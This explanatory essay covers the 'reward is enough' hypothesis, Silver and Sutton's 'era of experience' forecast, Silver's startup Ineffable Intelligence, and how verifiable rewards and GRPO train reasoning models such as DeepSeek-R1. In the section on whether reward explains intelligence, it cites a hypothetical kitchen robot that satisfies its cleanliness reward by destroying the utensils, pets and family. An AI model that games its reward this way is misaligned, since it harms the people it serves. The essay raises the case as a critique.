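# The "Era of Experience" Proposal, Verifiable Rewards and the Claim That Reward Is Enough

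## Reinforcement learning and the claim that reward is enough

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns to get more reward. In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, four researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, published *Reward is Enough*, which proposed that maximizing reward could account for intelligence as a whole. Silver and Sutton returned to the theme in April 2025 with an essay on what they called the "era of experience", which forecasts AI that surpasses people by learning from its own interactions with the world. How far the 2021 claim supports that forecast depends on what the claim meant.

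### Agents, rewards and values

Suppose a cleaning robot has to find its charging dock in an unfamiliar flat. The robot is the agent and the flat is its environment. After each move, the robot's sensors give it a new observation. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes the general loop, in which the agent keeps an internal state, updates it with each observation, and passes it to a policy, the rule for choosing the next action. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. The designer adds a reward, say 10 for reaching the dock and 0 for every other move.

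Rewards can come late, so the agent needs a way to compare courses of action that pay off at different times. The usual measure is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ the reward after the one following, and so on. The discount γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. With γ at 0.9, a route that reaches the dock on the third move has a return of 0.9² × 10, or 8.1, while a detour that takes five moves has a return of 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. Murphy's basic formula omits the discount and adds up the plain rewards over a fixed number of steps, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1. Both routes then have a return of 10, so the robot has no reason to prefer the shorter one.

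A value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return to expect from a given situation. If the robot takes the short route from the hallway half the time and the detour half the time, the hallway has a value of about 7.3. As the robot learns to take the short route more often, its estimate of that value rises towards 8.1.

Value functions matter most where rewards are rare. Sutton illustrated this with chess in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. The reward is zero until the game ends, but a good player has a sense throughout of whether things are going well. That sense is the value function, a prediction of the final result learned from earlier results. A sudden rise or fall in this prediction gives the learner feedback long before checkmate.

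### How language models learn

Chatbots get most of their ability from pretraining, in which developers train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, throughout an enormous quantity of human writing. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the network to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the model doesn't act in a world or receive rewards for what happens there. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because human documents contain both.

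Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a language model into a useful assistant. People read pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, on those choices to give each answer a score r. In the usual set-up, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so if A scores two points more than B, people should prefer A about 88 per cent of the time.

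The language model is now the agent. Its situation is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far, each new word is an action, and the reward is the reward model's score for the finished answer. Developers normally add a penalty for straying far from the original model, because training can otherwise drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

### The hypothesis and its argument

According to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, an agent's intelligence, and every ability that goes with it, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, an agent sees, remembers and talks because these abilities help it gain reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes this wording and disputes the hypothesis, rejecting its treatment of reward as a single number.

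One of the paper's examples, which appears in McGill University's lecture slides *Reward is Enough*, is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, the opposite of hunger. To keep hunger down, the squirrel must tell good nuts from bad and have the motor control to collect them. Because food runs short in winter, it must also plan where to hide its nuts and remember where it put them. Other squirrels steal, so it needs enough social intelligence to bluff about where its stores are. The squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for each of these abilities. Silver and colleagues think that explaining abilities through reward is also better because it accounts for why they exist. For example, an animal that can tell a crocodile from a log avoids being eaten.

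One engineering example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. According to the McGill slides, earlier researchers had treated the shape of a position, local tactics and the endgame as separate problems. AlphaGo's only objective was to win, and it became competent at all three by pursuing that objective.

The Next Web's *DeepMind researchers say reinforcement learning is the key to cracking general AI* (2021) quotes enough of the paper to set its argument out as a chain:

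1. The natural world, and presumably the environments that future artificial agents will face, are so complex that nothing succeeds in them without sophisticated abilities.
2. Reward measures success.
3. So behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment has to include those abilities.
4. An agent that can go on improving its cumulative reward will in the end acquire whatever abilities its environment keeps demanding.
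5. If its stream of experience is rich enough, a single reward should therefore suffice for artificial general intelligence.

Steps 1 to 3 are plausible, but they describe what the best possible behaviour would look like, not how a learner would find it. The argument depends mainly on step 4, which assumes an agent that never stops improving and doesn't specify how long the result would take. It also depends heavily on the environment. According to the McGill slides, the natural world is rich enough, but most of the environments used in reinforcement learning research definitely are not. The slides suggest a different title, "Interaction + Goals are enough".

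### Three claims that share a slogan

People who disagree about whether reward is enough often have different claims in mind. The chain of reasoning above supports the claim that maximising reward *can* produce general ability. A further claim is that this can happen within a practical time and with only as much experience as a real system could collect.

The reward hypothesis is older than the claim that reward is enough, and different from it. It is the view that any goal can be written as a reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among three dogmas that have shaped the field, and argues that researchers should drop the other two and take a more nuanced view of this one.

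A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Somebody might accept that every goal can be expressed as a reward, but expect the search for the right behaviour to take impossibly long. Somebody else might think that a reward for finding food could be enough for a squirrel-like machine to develop general intelligence, but doubt that a single number can express what a family wants from its household robot.

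Sutton accepts the reward hypothesis, though he told Hanson in the AIhub interview that it took him many years to become comfortable with it. He was more guarded about the route to intelligence. When Hanson complained that the 2021 paper didn't cover how an agent builds a model of its world, Sutton answered that the omission was deliberate: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." In other words, reward specifies what the agent has to achieve, not how to achieve it. That is much more modest than the paper's title or step 4, which is a claim about what a learner will end up able to do.

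### Does reward explain intelligence?

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat made the bluntest objection, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). Silver and colleagues define intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to the doctor in Molière who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

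Sutton came close to conceding that the hypothesis is true by definition when he told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If it is a definition, it explains nothing. But the hypothesis also includes a claim that could turn out to be false, namely that a learner given one simple reward in a rich world will develop perception, memory and language without anyone designing it to have them.

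A related worry is that reward can be made to fit any behaviour after the event. Roitblat recalls Noam Chomsky's attack on the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to explain human speech by past reinforcement. If a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to suppose that the person was once rewarded for saying that word in response to some feature of the painting. If the person had said "crooked", he would have supposed the same about another feature. The philosopher Patricia Churchland's response to the 2021 paper is a small example of this flexibility. She admired the paper but told The Next Web that it neglected the bonds that make animals risk their lives for their young, a gap she thought was easy to close by letting the reward cover "me-and-mine". She may be right, but if a theory can absorb counterexamples this easily, its proponents need to state in advance what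 would count against it.

Roitblat's more substantial argument is that reward can select among behaviours but cannot create them. A mouse in a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and steer by sonar. Evolution gets its raw material from mutation and recombination, and artificial agents get theirs from programmers. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that DeepMind described as learning from a blank slate, started with the rules, a fixed representation of the board, a method for searching moves and a copy of itself as an opponent, so it never had to find out that it was playing a game. This seems right about AlphaZero, and it limits what success at Go can show about less orderly environments. The argument is not decisive, because Silver and colleagues can reply that evolution produced the programmers too, and they count reproductive success as one possible reward signal.

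*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) answers that reply at length. Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, argues that most genetic variation is neutral, that evolution explores without a direction, and that reproduction is necessary for evolution but is not its objective. He adds that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by weight, which counts against the expectation that reproductive success leads to intelligence. Even on Glukhov's account, selection removes harmful changes, so part of the disagreement is about what "maximise" means. The point about plants is harder to answer, because a simple objective in a demanding world has many solutions, and most of them do not involve thinking.

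Glukhov makes a similar point about another of the paper's examples, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. Silver and colleagues say that to maximise this reward the robot must come to understand utensils, predict mess from conversation and coax children into tidier habits. Glukhov replies that it could instead keep the kitchen clean permanently by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Doing all of that would take plenty of perception and planning, so the example mostly shows that such a reward is unwise. But a robot that only smashed every plate would need neither language nor social intelligence, and this weakens step 3, because the abilities follow only if the environment offers no easy way to earn the reward. Glukhov concludes that people must block the easy ways beforehand by imposing constraints, and that human intelligence has then entered the system from outside.

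Glukhov also doubts that optimisation can invent. If someone sends a message over a noisy line N times, the chance of error falls exponentially with N while the length of the transmission grows in proportion to it, so trial and error could find a good compromise. Modern storage instead uses block codes, which add a short summary to each block of data so that a limited amount of damage can be repaired. Glukhov considers this different in kind from a better choice of N, and thinks a reward-driven agent could never discover it. He gives no proof and says only that one cannot imagine it. But Hanson recalled in the AIhub interview that observers of AlphaGo saw board shapes that had never appeared before and called them creative, so what people can imagine was already a doubtful guide to what such an agent can discover.

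### Does it work in time?

"Reward Is Enough" and its critics are much closer on speed. Roitblat told The Next Web that trial and error might be enough with unlimited time, but that otherwise it is like monkeys at typewriters. For example, if only one sequence of twenty moves leads the cleaning robot through a maze to its dock, and the robot picks one of four directions at random at each step, it will succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. A value function helps enormously after the first success, because credit can then spread back along the path, but until then the robot has no reward to learn from.

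Silver and colleagues offered no "theoretical guarantee on the sample efficiency" of reinforcement learning agents, that is, on how much experience an agent needs to learn something. The Next Web reported that an agent might need centuries' worth of play to master one computer game, and that a slight change to the environment often meant training it all over again. The McGill slides describe maximising reward efficiently as the challenge for researchers in the field.

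Glukhov sees problems with trial and error beyond the number of attempts it takes. A kitchen robot cannot learn to keep glasses intact by repeatedly breaking them while a person checks on it occasionally. Learning from average results also requires the agent to face the same decision many times, and some decisions arise only once. Both points apply more to the physical world than to simulators, where breaking a glass does no harm.

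As long as sample efficiency stayed unsolved, the hypothesis could be true but of little use to anyone building a system. That is roughly how it looked in 2021. The paper's demonstrations came from games and robotic environments, while the striking progress in language came from text prediction, as acknowledged in the McGill slides. This is partly because text provides more feedback. A page of five hundred words gives a model about five hundred corrections, one for each word it tries to predict, while a game of chess gives one result. A model trained on human writing also starts far ahead of monkeys typing at random, since it already produces sentences that a person might have written.

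In the slide talk *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton captures the mood by quoting the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, who called reward "the cherry on top of the cake of intelligence". In LeCun's picture, most of the cake is learning by prediction, without any reward. RLHF fitted this picture fairly well, since it was a comparatively short finishing stage whose reward came from a model of people's preferences rather than a rich environment. The McGill slides do include one reservation, that text prediction might never produce language tied to action or conversation held for a purpose, and they still present reward as the way to get those.

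## The argument that AI must learn from its own experience

If most of a language model's ability comes from predicting human text, its progress depends on a supply of human text that is still worth predicting. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argued that the supply was nearly exhausted. They wrote the essay as a chapter for an MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*, and Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, was reporting on it by 24 April 2025. Their reasoning comes to this:

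1. The human data that can still improve a strong model is running out, above all in mathematics, coding and science.
2. Imitating people reproduces what people can do. By itself it won't yield new theorems or technologies, because those aren't in the data.
3. An agent that acts in an environment produces fresh data, and the data gets better as the agent does.
4. The world is full of measurable quantities that could serve as rewards.
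5. Present methods are good enough to begin.
6. So agents that learn mainly from experience will surpass people in many fields, and their experience will come to dwarf the human data in today's systems.

The reward-is-enough hypothesis plays only a small part in the argument. Silver and Sutton briefly cite it to argue that a single reward "may be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence", then concede that users don't seem able to steer a single-reward agent towards whatever they want. The forecast could therefore come true even if the hypothesis is false. It requires only that experience be a better source of further improvement than human text, which is a narrower claim and easier to check.

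### Three eras

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning systems practised inside a game or simulator with a clear reward. They equalled or beat people at backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft II, and one learned to solve a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. These systems never progressed from simulators to the problems of ordinary life. Chess has a single, agreed reward, whereas running a household involves many, most of them hard to write down.

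In the era of human data, researchers avoided this difficulty by training on huge collections of text, which contain examples of almost every kind of task. A single model could then write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. Researchers largely dropped the older approach, and Silver and Sutton think the field lost a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself as a result. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning also fell out of use, because a chatbot that answers one question at a time and is rated by a person has little need to explore or to estimate rewards months ahead.

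In the essay, the era of experience is supposed to combine the generality AI gained from text with the capacity for discovery it gained from simulators, so the new agents don't have to start from nothing.

### What the new agents would do differently

Little carries over from one chatbot conversation to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents with a single stream of experience that runs for months or years, so that they can accept a loss now for a gain much later. One of their examples is a health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices. It tracks sleep, activity and diet over many months and changes its advice as trends become clear.

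The agents would also do more than exchange text. By 2025 language models could call other programs, a skill they at first learned mostly by copying human examples, and a few prototypes operated a computer through the same interface a person uses. Silver and Sutton expected agents to go on to monitor environmental sensors, operate a telescope remotely and move a robotic arm in a laboratory. Their rewards would be "grounded", meaning based on an action's results rather than an expert's prior judgment of it.

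The last difference, in how the agents reason, is the most speculative. Reasoning models write out steps in human language before they answer. Silver and Sutton accept that a model can in principle carry out any computation this way, since it can write notes and read them back, but they think human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium. They expect agents to find others, perhaps symbolic or numerical ones that people can't read. They also want an agent to have a world model, a learned predictor of what its actions will cause. Before suggesting a local gym, for example, the health assistant could predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would change, and compare that with the prediction for a health podcast.

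"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses a historical example to argue that AI must learn from its own experience. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, so an agent that can't run tests will remain "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". This is a good argument for experiments but a weaker one against human data, since Newton also learned from reading his predecessors.

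### AlphaZero and AlphaProof

AlphaZero is the essay's main example of what learning from experience can achieve. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses both to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. The program plays a full game against itself this way. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimates of the result towards the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

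Self-play shows what Silver and Sutton mean by data that improves with the agent. The opponent is a copy of the learner, so it is always about as strong as the learner, whereas a fixed library of amateur games becomes less and less useful to a player who is already stronger than the amateurs. AlphaZero, which learned through self-play, found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play both games. It also kept getting better with larger networks, more games and more thinking time, and Silver and Sutton call this scalability "potentially unlimited".

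The essay cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems, as evidence that the method also works in a less tidy domain than board games. AlphaProof writes its proofs in a formal language, Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Proving a theorem then resembles a game in which the position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is a step of the proof, and the program wins when the checker accepts the result. AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. According to Silver and Sutton, its reinforcement learning then generated a hundred million more. The checker matters as much as the number of proofs, because without it the program would also learn from incorrect proofs as if they were correct.

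At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, it earned a silver medallist's score, though AlphaProof needed days of computing and contestants get only nine hours. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated a great many variants of the question and trained on them before returning to the original.

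The growth from a hundred thousand proofs to a hundred million makes AlphaProof look somewhat more independent of people than it was, because it counts proofs rather than problems. In Go, self-play generates both the problems and the solutions. AlphaProof needed many problems to practise on, and DeepMind got them by having a language model translate human-written mathematics problems into Lean. So AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can use experience to greatly extend human-written material, but not that it can learn without any.

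### Is human data running out?

Silver and Sutton say that the best sources of human data have been or soon will be used up, and that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing". Their essay doesn't demonstrate this, because it includes no estimate of how much useful text is left and no curve of diminishing returns.

A curve of that kind appeared in November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well its base models predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and note the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Do the same for every word or piece of a word in a test text, take the negative logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

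log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

On a set of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, where lower is better. These scores mean that the models typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI-evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

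Silver and Sutton were writing while pretraining progress was flat, and their description fits OpenAI well for that period. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's base model, which came nearly three years after GPT-4's, was hardly better at prediction. He infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the move to reasoning models. Pretraining then started to improve again, and quickly. Raschka says he had always maintained that pretraining wasn't levelling off and was merely boring, while reinforcement learning got the attention. His claim fits the curve much better for 2026 than for the years before.

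The cause of the flat stretch matters more to the argument than the flat stretch itself. If useful text had been running out, the flat years would support the essay. But OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to AI helping with the work. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research more or less at once. gw doesn't claim to know this, only that it is the explanation others must improve on. If gw is right, the flat stretch came from one company's engineering and had little to do with the supply of text.

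The curve itself calls for caution, since it comes from one company and one rather small set of code. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects its shape is an artefact of measurement, and mentions one possible cause. OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. Longer pieces are harder to guess, so the change could have hidden real progress after GPT-4. It wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless the company changed the splitting again. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time, so the improvement at least isn't peculiar to OpenAI's test.

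None of this shows how much useful human text remains. A developer can lower a model's loss by getting more out of the same text, and Pachocki doesn't say how much of the newer models' training material was written by people. The essay conflates the amount of human text available with how much a model can learn from it. The supply may well be nearly used up, but by late 2026 the claim that pretraining gains were slowing was no longer true of the company that had published the most detailed figures.

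### A ceiling or a head start

Silver told WIRED that human data is like a fossil fuel that provided an amazing shortcut, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. He compared a system that learns for itself to a renewable source, because it can keep learning without limit.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from the comparison between human data and fossil fuels. Fossil fuels powered the economies that eventually built solar panels, and nobody could have gone directly from water wheels to solar panels. He sees human data as a similar head start, worth using even though it will run out.

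Go provides evidence for both sides. AlphaGo learned first from records of human games, and that start was enough to take it past the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. So human games weren't necessary, and may have held AlphaGo back. But DeepMind could start from random moves only because a simulated game takes little compute and always ends with a winner. In most of life, an agent acting at random hardly ever earns any reward. Pretraining gets round this problem. If a language model can prove a theorem once in a thousand tries, a few thousand tries will give reinforcement learning some successes to learn from.

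Mathematics has since become the best test of whether starting from human data imposes a limit. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to solve them one after another. According to thezvi's *AI #189*, the company released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October 2026, using an average of about three hours of heavy computing per question. The following month, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude released what Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, calls a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *AI #196*, also by thezvi, treats the matter as settled and adds that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

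Even if many of these results fail under scrutiny, models that began by predicting human text have produced mathematics that wasn't in the text. This counts heavily against the idea that starting from human data limits what a system can achieve. Silver and Sutton wrote that imitation "in isolation" would fall short, and the results don't refute that, because developers also train these models with reinforcement learning. People disagree about which stage of training is responsible for these abilities. OpenAI's Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates them and later techniques draw them out. But he also notes that reasoning in written steps makes models drastically more capable without lowering their log-perplexity, so his measure of prediction misses a large part of the improvement.

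### Experience outside games and proofs

AlphaZero and AlphaProof could gather millions of experiences because each attempt took little time and a program could judge the result. If the essay's health assistant has to wait a night to see how a piece of advice affects someone's sleep, a hundred million trials with one user would take about 274,000 years. A million users would reduce that to a hundred nights, but the assistant would then be learning mostly about other people, when it was meant to adapt to one user. A good world model would help by letting the assistant test advice on predictions first, but the assistant would still have to learn that model from the same nightly results.

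Silver and Sutton are right that there are many things to measure, and they list profit, exam results, likes, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels among them. But a signal that can be measured isn't always a good reward. In chess the reward is what the player wants, whereas an exam result is only evidence that a student has learned Spanish, and the student can get it by cramming. Silver and Sutton's answer is to let users adjust how the signals combine, so this premise depends on how well that adjustment works.

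Silver and Sutton are most optimistic about methods. They think today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a powerful enough foundation, and they cite the agents that operate computers, along with AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yet they also list problems that make up a large part of the subject and that researchers still have to solve: how to estimate value from a stream that hasn't finished, how to explore in the real world, how to build world models that capture its complexity, and how to reason over ever longer periods. They don't return to the question of how much experience an agent would need, which the 2021 paper left open. The premise is plausible as a claim that researchers can start, and the computer-using agents that followed support it, but it gives very little indication of when the new methods would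 overtake the old ones.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, on a bolder version of the argument. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he left because he regards language models as fundamentally limited by being built on human knowledge, and he wants an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of knowledge for itself. The company dates from November 2025, and he became a director in January 2026.

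*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two partners at the investment firm Sequoia, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that gets all its knowledge from its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. Huang and Lin are investors, so they are describing what the company has promised. The plan goes well beyond the 2025 essay, in which experience was to be the main source of learning but not the only one, and has more in common with the 2021 paper. In Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*, Silver himself describes the goal as a law that would explain all intelligence as Darwin's explained all life.

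In February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, Sequoia was leading talks that valued Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, at about $4 billion before new investment. By April the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) calls this the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Welingelichte Kringen names Nvidia, Google and the British state's AI fund among the backers. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

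In September Ineffable added six cofounders, four of them former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's. Kahn notes that three of the four worked with him on AlphaStar, the program that reached the top level at StarCraft II, and that one of the three, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable. AlphaStar is an awkward precedent for a company that wants to avoid human data, because the program started by imitating recordings of human games and only then improved by playing. StarCraft has far more possible moves at each moment than Go, and most of them lead nowhere, so a beginner that acts at random learns very slowly. A superlearner would face the same difficulty in a much larger world. Press coverage of Ineffable up to December 2026 dealt with its money, chips and staff, and reported no experimental results.

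## How verifiable rewards train reasoning models

DeepSeek trained R1, which Silver and Sutton cite in support of present methods, largely by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a language model writes an answer, and a program called the verifier checks it and returns a reward, normally 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The verifier replaces the reward model used in RLHF, and the rest of the loop is the same.

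Human preferences are an imperfect basis for a reward because they are partly a matter of taste, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains, whereas a program can check the answer to a maths or coding problem. The program doesn't need to be able to solve the problem itself. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which is hard to complete but easy to check.

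Training adjusts the model's settings, θ, to maximise

J(θ) = E[V(q, o)] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here q is a question, o is an answer that the policy π_θ writes, and V is the verifier's reward. E is the average over questions and answers, so when every reward is 0 or 1, the first term is the fraction of answers that are correct. The second term, which RLHF also uses, penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the penalty's weight. Some papers leave the penalty out, including *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

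### One training step

Suppose the question is a competition problem whose answer is 204. The policy writes eight solutions, choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the solutions differ. The verifier compares the final number in each solution with 204. Two match and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.

The next step depends on the algorithm. DeepSeek's is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and it compares each answer with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

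A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58.

The training program then adjusts the network to make the tokens in the two correct answers more probable and those in the six wrong answers less probable. All the tokens in an answer share the same advantage because the verifier checks only the final result. Training therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a correct answer, and it penalizes every line of a wrong answer even if only the last line was mistaken. Over many thousands of answers these errors should mostly cancel out, since good steps appear more often in answers that end correctly.

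GRPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy. It divides each token's new probability by its old one, and pushing that ratio past a set limit does not improve the training objective any further. With a limit of 20 per cent, for example, raising the probability of a token in a correct answer from 0.50 improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.60.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives unusual results more weight. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, while if seven are correct, each has an advantage of +0.38. The choice of divisor seems to matter little. Khatri and colleagues tried dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all, and the three performed about equally well.

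The group average replaces the value function used in an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains this function as a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose GRPO instead in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to the paper's supplement, the second network takes a lot of compute, and its predictions are unreliable when a model reasons at length, because the model may later contradict what it wrote at the start. In DeepSeek's comparison on maths problems, PPO with its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after it was tuned to rely on the final reward rather than on the value network's estimates along the way.

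A leading example of learning from experience in language models dropped the value function, one of the ideas that Silver and Sutton want to bring back. Training works without one because the model can attempt the same question many times and get a result immediately after each attempt. By contrast, a health assistant can't repeat the same year with the same user and compare the results.

### Questions that teach nothing

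If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every advantage 0, and the policy learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all eight are right, because every reward again equals the mean. A question is useful for training only while the policy solves it on some attempts and fails on others.

Training on hard problems therefore takes a lot of computing. If a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and writes 16 answers at a time, only about 1.6 per cent of groups will contain a correct answer, and the computing for the rest is wasted. Khatri and colleagues drop any group whose rewards are all the same, and permanently remove a question once the policy gets it right at least 90 per cent of the time. Both changes improved the performance they projected for long training runs.

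Those measures save computation, but they don't help a policy solve a problem it always fails. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) put worked examples in front of half the training questions at first and none by the end. One test used Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that rarely appears in public code. The starting model solved none of the problems, and only 3.1 per cent of its programs were valid Q. After ordinary GRPO training, 89.1 per cent were valid, but the model solved only 5.0 per cent of the problems. When training included the worked examples, it solved 26.3 per cent.

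Adding examples doesn't always help. With a different learning algorithm, they made results worse on two of five kinds of puzzle. They are also demonstrations, which learning from experience was supposed to make less necessary. The Q examples came from an existing collection of verified code, and a stronger language model wrote the reasoning for the puzzles.

### From Tülu 3 to DeepSeek-R1

The name RLVR dates from 2024, when Nathan Lambert and colleagues used the method in Tülu 3, an open recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. Earlier systems such as AlphaProof already used automatic checks to reward a model.

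OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model also from 2024, made the approach famous. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning for its results in maths and coding but didn't publish the training recipe. DeepSeek published its own in a January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Guo and colleagues' peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* that September. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), an AI researcher said DeepSeek's model had been "quite influential" in the field.

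R1-Zero, the more revealing of DeepSeek's two models, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Between those two stages, developers usually train a model on human-written example answers. DeepSeek skipped this step because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a network with 671 billion parameters that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Fixed rules determined R1-Zero's reward. They checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format, with the reasoning before the answer and each between its own markers, but they did not assess the quality of the reasoning.

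DeepSeek's reasoning questions included about 26,000 in maths, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 bugs to fix in real software. For code, the verifier ran the program on hidden tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because ordinary written proofs are difficult to check automatically.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school pupils, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. The trained model reached 86.7 per cent when it answered each question several times and took the most common answer. Both scores after training are far above the average for human contestants.

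R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily to thousands of tokens, though the training didn't reward length. It increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches when one failed. In one transcript, an intermediate version stops in the middle of some algebra, writes that this is an "aha moment" and starts the equation again. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Guo and colleagues describe all this as self-evolution, and as evidence that a model with the right incentives will learn to reason without being taught how.

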